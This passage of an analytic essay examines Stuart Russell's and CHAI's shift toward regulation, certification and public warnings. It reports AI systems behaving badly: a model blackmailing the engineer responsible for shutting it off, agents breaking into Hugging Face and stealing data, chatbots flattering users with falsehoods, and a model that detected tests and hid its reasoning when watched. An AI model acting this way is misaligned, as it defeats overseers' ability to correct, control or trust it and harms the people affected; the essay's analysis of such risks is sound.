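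Russell's view of universities bears more directly on CHAI's purpose. He told ERR that researchers had found something that more or less works and were now rushing ahead with that one idea. He compared training a neural network to training an electrical circuit. People stopped wiring circuits for each calculation once they had general-purpose computers and could write programs, so he found it odd to go back. Researchers train circuits rather than programs because a small change usually breaks a program, which makes it hard to improve one gradually, as training requires. He wondered whether someone could design a programming language without this weakness, and said that researchers following the current approach do not look for answers to such questions.

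When the interviewer remarked that it must be hard to work against the market, Russell replied that universities exist so that researchers can work on fundamental problems without having to rush out the next product. He pointed out that some researchers kept working on neural networks during the 1980s boom in expert systems (programs built from rules supplied by human specialists), and that large language models would not exist otherwise. Neglected ideas can succeed, as this example shows, though many never do. If this idea succeeded, it would also help with proof, because engineers can usually say what each part of a program does but not what each part of a trained network does.

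Russell still held CHAI's first idea. He complained to ERR that companies train chatbots to please their users, so the chatbots tell people what they want to hear even when it is false. His remedy was a machine that is never completely sure of its objective. According to Daily Baltic's English summary of the interview, *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026), he added that such a machine should put humanity's interests above its user's when it lacks information. The first assistance game had only one human, so this conflict could not arise. Designers would now have to decide what counts as humanity's interest when people disagree.

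Ten years after the off-switch game, Russell still wanted machines to be uncertain, but he also wanted protections that did not depend on what a machine believed. One was a lock that manufacturers would build into their chips and nobody could remove. Another was a cryptographic shutdown code that a dangerous agent could not crack, disable or escape by copying itself.

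## Why did regulation and public warnings take a larger place?

Chip makers are unlikely to install a lock that nobody can remove unless governments require it. By 2026 Russell was asking governments for far more than this requirement, and warning the public about extinction in many interviews. The center's first reasons for talking to governments were more modest.

### The case for acting early

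In the 2020 report, Russell wrote that world leaders need to understand AI's risks to individuals and society because they take part in policy decisions. He had advised the UN secretary-general, the French president, the British prime minister's office and many parts of the American military and intelligence services. Andrew Critch had briefed the Singaporean prime minister's office. The report doesn't describe the advice or any decision that followed from it.

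The reason for acting early was Paul Berg's warning that regulation would come too late once company scientists dominated research. Berg had helped organize the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of gene splicing, and biologists had held off from some experiments while they worked out rules. He wanted scientists at publicly funded institutions to develop regulation with the public. A university center can fill that role more easily than a company laboratory because the center has no product to protect.

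CHAI gained its large audience too late by Berg's standard, because companies were already building the most capable AI when ChatGPT appeared. Russell has since turned to comparing AI with aircraft and medicines. These comparisons suit his case better, since companies dominate both industries and governments still regulate them.

CHAI also wanted to prevent an arms race in which countries deploy unsafe systems to keep up with each other. In 2020 it invited 24 Chinese participants to its workshop, and Russell held a long meeting with Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. He hoped Chinese researchers would also help develop the new model.

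Some of the center's mathematics served the same purpose. Countries may race because they can't agree on how to share control of a powerful system, especially if they disagree about the facts. Critch and Russell had studied what an efficient agreement would look like. Suppose two governments share an AI system that manages a river, and one thinks the chance of drought is 80% while the other thinks it is 20%. Under such an agreement, they start with equal influence, which then shifts toward whichever government predicted the weather better. The first government gets 80% of the influence after a drought, and the second gets the same share after a wet year. By its own forecast, each expects an average of 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), so both prefer this to a permanent half share. The result helps only governments that are already willing to share a system.

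CHAI had a practical reason to concentrate on Europe. Russell thought the EU was well ahead of the United States and China on AI regulation, and noted that many commentators saw its data protection law as a de facto global standard. If its AI rules also became a global standard, persuading EU lawmakers could change how companies behaved everywhere.

### Why autonomous weapons?

Russell had campaigned for years against weapons that choose and attack people without a human decision. The 2020 report links this campaign to existential risk in two ways, though it looks like a separate cause because such weapons are dangerous even when they do exactly what their owners want. First, if governments can't agree to restrict AI that decides to kill people, they may find it harder to restrict any other kind. Second, if people lose control of an AI system, large numbers of computer-controlled weapons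 would make the result worse.

The first link depends on the campaign succeeding. A treaty would show that countries can give up a useful form of AI, but a long public failure would set a precedent as well. Weapons are also a hard place to start, since armies want them and can hide them.

The second link is more direct, but a ban on autonomous weapons would only partly deal with it, because a hostile system could also take over drones that people normally fly by remote control. In his September 2026 interview with NDTV, Russell extended this worry to civilian machines, describing millions of household robots as potential appendages of one AI system running in data centers.

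### What changed after ChatGPT

In the 2023 report, Russell treated policy as no longer hypothetical for CHAI. He had long worked with diplomats on weapons, but the general regulation of AI had become much more urgent. CHAI had hired a political scientist, Brian Judge, as a full-time policy fellow in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release.

According to the report's dated list of meetings, Russell joined a British Foreign Office consultation on existential risk from AI in January 2023, attended a meeting at 10 Downing Street in March, and met the staff of three US senators on 14 April. The report's introduction describes this as engaging with members of Congress "including senate majority leader Charles Schumer", but the list records a meeting with Schumer's staff. Nearly all the meetings were Russell's, so CHAI's policy work depended on him even more than its research did.

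In March 2023 Russell signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for every AI laboratory to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. Russell then explained his reasons on CNN and NPR and in Indian and Chinese media. No major laboratory is known to have paused because of the letter, and Elon Musk, who also signed it, announced a new AI company that July.

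The letter attracted attention, and in July 2023 Russell proposed more specific measures when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Yoshua Bengio and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He asked for a right to know whether one is dealing with a person or a machine, a ban on algorithms that can decide to kill people, and a shutdown mechanism for systems that break into other computers or copy themselves. He also wanted regulators to force companies to withdraw systems that broke the rules.

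A pause gives people more time but, unlike these demands, doesn't specify what anyone must do with it. A rule against breaking into other computers applies however fast or slowly companies work. It turned out to be relevant in 2026 when, Russell told NDTV, OpenAI lost control of AI agents that broke into another company, Hugging Face, and stole information.

Russell also helped build the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. It aims to ensure that AI systems operate safely and ethically by shaping policy, promoting research and building a community. InternetUA's *Не сповільнювати, а сертифікувати* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Guardian article, identifies him as its president. Because CHAI has no known progress report after May 2023, his recent statements are better evidence of his own views than of the center's.

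### Did Russell change the EU's AI law?

The 2023 report makes one unusually specific claim of influence, that Russell's involvement was "instrumental in elevating recommender systems to 'high-risk'" in the EU's AI Act. The act requires companies that make high-risk systems to manage risks, keep technical records and provide for human oversight, among other duties.

The claim is dated 31 May 2023, before there was an act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal did not list social media recommenders as a high-risk use. Two committees of the European Parliament backed a version that listed them in May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted it as its negotiating position on 14 June. That version covered the recommender systems that very large social media platforms use to select their users' posts, but not other recommenders, such as those that suggest films or products.

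The Parliament then had to agree on a final text with the member states, and the law adopted in 2024 left social media recommenders off the high-risk list. The list does include AI systems intended to influence how people vote, but a system built to keep people scrolling would not normally qualify. Large platforms still have to assess the risks from their recommenders under a separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, which predates the Parliament's vote.

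CHAI was therefore right about the direction of the Parliament's text but wrong to describe the matter as settled. Russell may well have helped, since he had several calls with members of the Parliament and the Commission's negotiators. But CHAI's statement is the only known evidence that he was instrumental, and other groups were lobbying on the same law. CHAI is not known to have corrected the claim after 2024.

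Even full success would have done little to advance the new model, because a platform could have met its duties by keeping better records and increasing human oversight while its recommender kept maximizing engagement.

The same report also overstated the outcome of the US Supreme Court case for which Jonathan Stray co-wrote his brief. The Court declined to decide how platforms' legal protection applied to recommendations, because it thought the plaintiffs had little prospect of winning anyway. The report notes that the brief came up in oral argument, then says the Court agreed that making platforms liable for users' speech was the wrong way to regulate.

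### Safety before release

By 2026 Russell had become much less willing to accept safety measures added to existing systems. Mint (2026) reported that at an event in New Delhi in February, he said companies build capable systems first and try to add safety later, which "just absolutely doesn't work" when the underlying technology is "intrinsically unsafe". The technology he meant was the training of language models on vast amounts of text.

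This fits his argument that machines trained to imitate people pick up human drives. Hindustan Times reports that in November he supported it with tests in which a model found compromising emails from the engineer responsible for switching it off and blackmailed the engineer. Researchers designed those situations to see whether a model would do this, so the tests show that it can happen, but not how often it would in ordinary use. They also don't establish that later training couldn't prevent it, which "intrinsically" seems to imply.

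In New Delhi he also compared AI with nuclear power. He said European plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year, while some AI companies put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20% and some of their engineers had told him 60% or 70%. He concluded that the industry exceeded the acceptable risk by a factor of "10 to 50 million". This can't be right by the nuclear standard, because even certain extinction within a year would exceed that limit by a factor of only 10 million. A 10% to 20% risk spread evenly over a decade would exceed it by a factor of roughly 100,000 to 200,000.

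The error doesn't excuse the industry, since a risk anywhere near that size would be intolerable. A bigger problem with the comparison is that nuclear engineers estimate failure rates from a known design and the reliability of its parts, while the extinction figures are people's opinions about something that has never happened.

That summer Russell discussed the politics with the writer Nils Gilman. In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman reports that the head of one AI company told Russell he expected governments to act only after a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive, whom Russell did not name, regarded this as the best case because the alternative was something larger and irreversible. Russell's examples of such a disaster included a cyberattack that shut down a national power grid or froze a country's financial system for weeks.

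Gilman took this to mean that the industry's leaders in general had come to accept a disaster, which is a lot to infer from one anonymous remark. His own account also includes a counterexample, in which the US Commerce Department didn't wait for a disaster before ordering Anthropic to suspend a new model, Fable 5, three days after its release because of its hacking abilities. The department lifted the restrictions a few weeks later. Russell also told Gilman that the White House had begun discussing an approval system like the one for medicines, which he believed would have been unthinkable six months earlier.

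In September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called for slower development. He compared his plan to the safety car in Formula 1, which makes every driver slow down without stopping the race. Independent assessors would work inside the companies, leading companies in democracies would share standards, and governments would then try to bring authoritarian states into a wider agreement.

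Russell thought the safety car was the wrong comparison. He told NDTV that slowing down was like approaching a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted a barrier that a company could pass only by showing that its system was safe. According to InternetUA, he said that a new aircraft enters service only after it passes its tests and the government certifies it, and that if this takes more than a year, so be it. He still saw some agreement with Amodei, whose essay also supported conditions for release.

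### Is alignment impossible?

The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible* appeared in October 2026, shortly after OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra. Tests had shown the model was deceptive and otherwise misaligned, and Russell said, "I think it's about time."

In InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), Russell said he had first used the term "value alignment" in 2014 and now regretted it, because people took it to mean building machines that know exactly what humans want. He called that unattainable. He also rejected the idea that designers can align a system once and then leave it to work by itself. These objections seem narrower than the article's title, which makes it sound as if he had given up on CHAI's goal.

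This is close to what he had believed since 2016. Assistance games start from the machine's uncertainty, so he could support them and still call perfect alignment impossible without contradicting himself. In the interview, he was correcting a word he had helped popularize more than changing his theory.

If nobody can build a perfectly aligned machine, a rule requiring one would ban every AI system. For a rule to be workable, regulators would need to require something less, such as evidence that a system will not copy itself or resist shutdown.

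### What would a rule replace?

CHAI's original plan relied on researchers and then companies choosing the new model because it worked better. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), a podcast episode from the careers advice charity 80,000 Hours, explains that companies may not choose safety even when they want it, because a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

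Gilman calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies each earn 3 if both wait until their systems are safe, and 1 if both release early. If only one releases early, it earns 4 and the other earns 0. Each company earns 1 more by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both do it and earn 1 instead of 3. If a regulator stops anyone from selling an uncertified system, releasing early earns nothing and waiting becomes the better choice. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had both said they would stop if everyone else did, as one would expect from companies in this position.

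A rule could therefore take the place of two steps in CHAI's chain, adoption by researchers and by companies. Researchers would have a large market for safety methods whether or not they accepted Russell's arguments. The rule would not favor assistance games in particular, since companies could use any method that passed.

Regulation can't replace the technical work, because someone still has to find a method that can pass certification. Aviation regulators certify aircraft that engineers already know how to make safe. If Russell is right that language models are intrinsically unsafe, none of them could honestly pass, and certification would ban the industry's main technology until someone invented a replacement. He seems willing to accept this, but it is a much larger demand than the comparison with aircraft suggests.

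Testing alone could not meet anything like the nuclear standard. If a system gets through n independent trials without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below one in 10 million would take around 30 million trials, representative of real use, with no failures.

AI systems also behave differently when they detect that someone is watching. According to 80,000 Hours, testers found that an OpenAI model, Astra, detected about half the time that it was in a test. It wrote out much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading that reasoning. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A certification rule would have blocked the release, but it would not have given the testers a way to determine whether the model was safe. The difficulty of testing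 such models is the best argument for Russell's preference for proof, though nobody yet knows how to prove much about a large language model.

A national rule also doesn't bind foreign competitors. Russell proposes that the United States, China and other countries agree on minimum standards, as countries did when they banned the gases that were destroying the ozone layer. He thinks each country has a reason to join because losing control of an AI system anywhere would endanger everyone. The ozone case was easier in one respect, because manufacturers could develop substitutes for the gases fairly quickly.

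In Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, from November 2026, Russell also rejected the argument that regulation would let China win. He said Chinese companies already need licenses and have to pass government tests, while the United States has only a few state disclosure rules and its companies disclaim liability for harm. He is right that China requires more before release, but its tests deal largely with forbidden content, so a model can pass them without anyone learning whether people could keep control of it. State rules in the United States also go slightly beyond disclosure, since an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require independent audits of the largest developers from 2028.

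### Are the warnings mistaken or harmful?

Some critics think Russell wants to regulate against a danger that is unlikely to arrive. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming anything like a separate species. They argue that drastic policies designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be normal in this sense. Licensing, for example, could concentrate the technology in a few companies and leave society less able to adapt.

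Russell had answered an older form of this objection in IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an essay drawn from his 2019 book. Some AI experts had claimed that superhuman AI was probably impossible. He replied that they offered no evidence, and that it was odd to defend the field by predicting that it would never achieve its goals. This reply works well against people who deny that very capable AI is possible, and progress since then has strengthened it. It is weaker against Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that greater capability has to mean a loss of control.

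Others accept that AI is dangerous but disagree about how soon. Sarah Erfani of the University of Melbourne, who shared the panel with Russell in New Delhi, told Mint that she did not expect "doom and gloom in the next five years". She still wanted researchers to work on vulnerabilities now, before it was too late, so she and Russell disagreed less in practice than their language suggests.

More suspicious critics see the warnings as good for business. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* quotes Aidan Gomez, founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, who asked whether a few dominant companies should set safety standards for the whole world. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, thinks companies asking for government intervention really want protection from competition. He says they can slow down without permission if they want to.

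Russell told NDTV that the theory doesn't fit the history. Sam Altman warned about extinction in 2015, before OpenAI existed, and Alan Turing, who had no shares to promote, expected in 1951 that machines would take control. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but a company that sincerely fears AI can still benefit from rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Certification has fixed costs, so Gomez's concern would remain even if nobody had bad motives. On Sacks's point, the prisoner's dilemma explains why a company might want a rule for everyone that it would not follow alone.

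In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two other critics of large language models made a different complaint about the pause letter. They argued that its talk of powerful future minds added to the hype around AI and drew attention away from harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. They wanted regulation too, but with more emphasis on transparency and accountability. Their complaint applies only partly to CHAI, which was working on recommender systems in the same months and trying to get the EU to regulate them, though few people who heard Russell call for a pause on television would have known about that work.

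Some of his recent examples probably make this problem worse. In NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?*, from November 2026, he suggested that superintelligent machines might "turn off the sun for a few days" or remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. His point was reasonable, since people can't foresee what a much more intelligent opponent would do. But lawmakers can't write rules against scenarios like turning off the sun, and skeptics can easily quote them. The break-in at Hugging Face by agents is a far better argument for regulation.

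The AI Impacts surveys show little sign that public campaigns turned AI researchers against safety, which Larks had feared would happen. The share of researchers who wanted society to prioritize safety more barely changed between the 2022 survey and the 2023 survey, which came several months after the pause letter.
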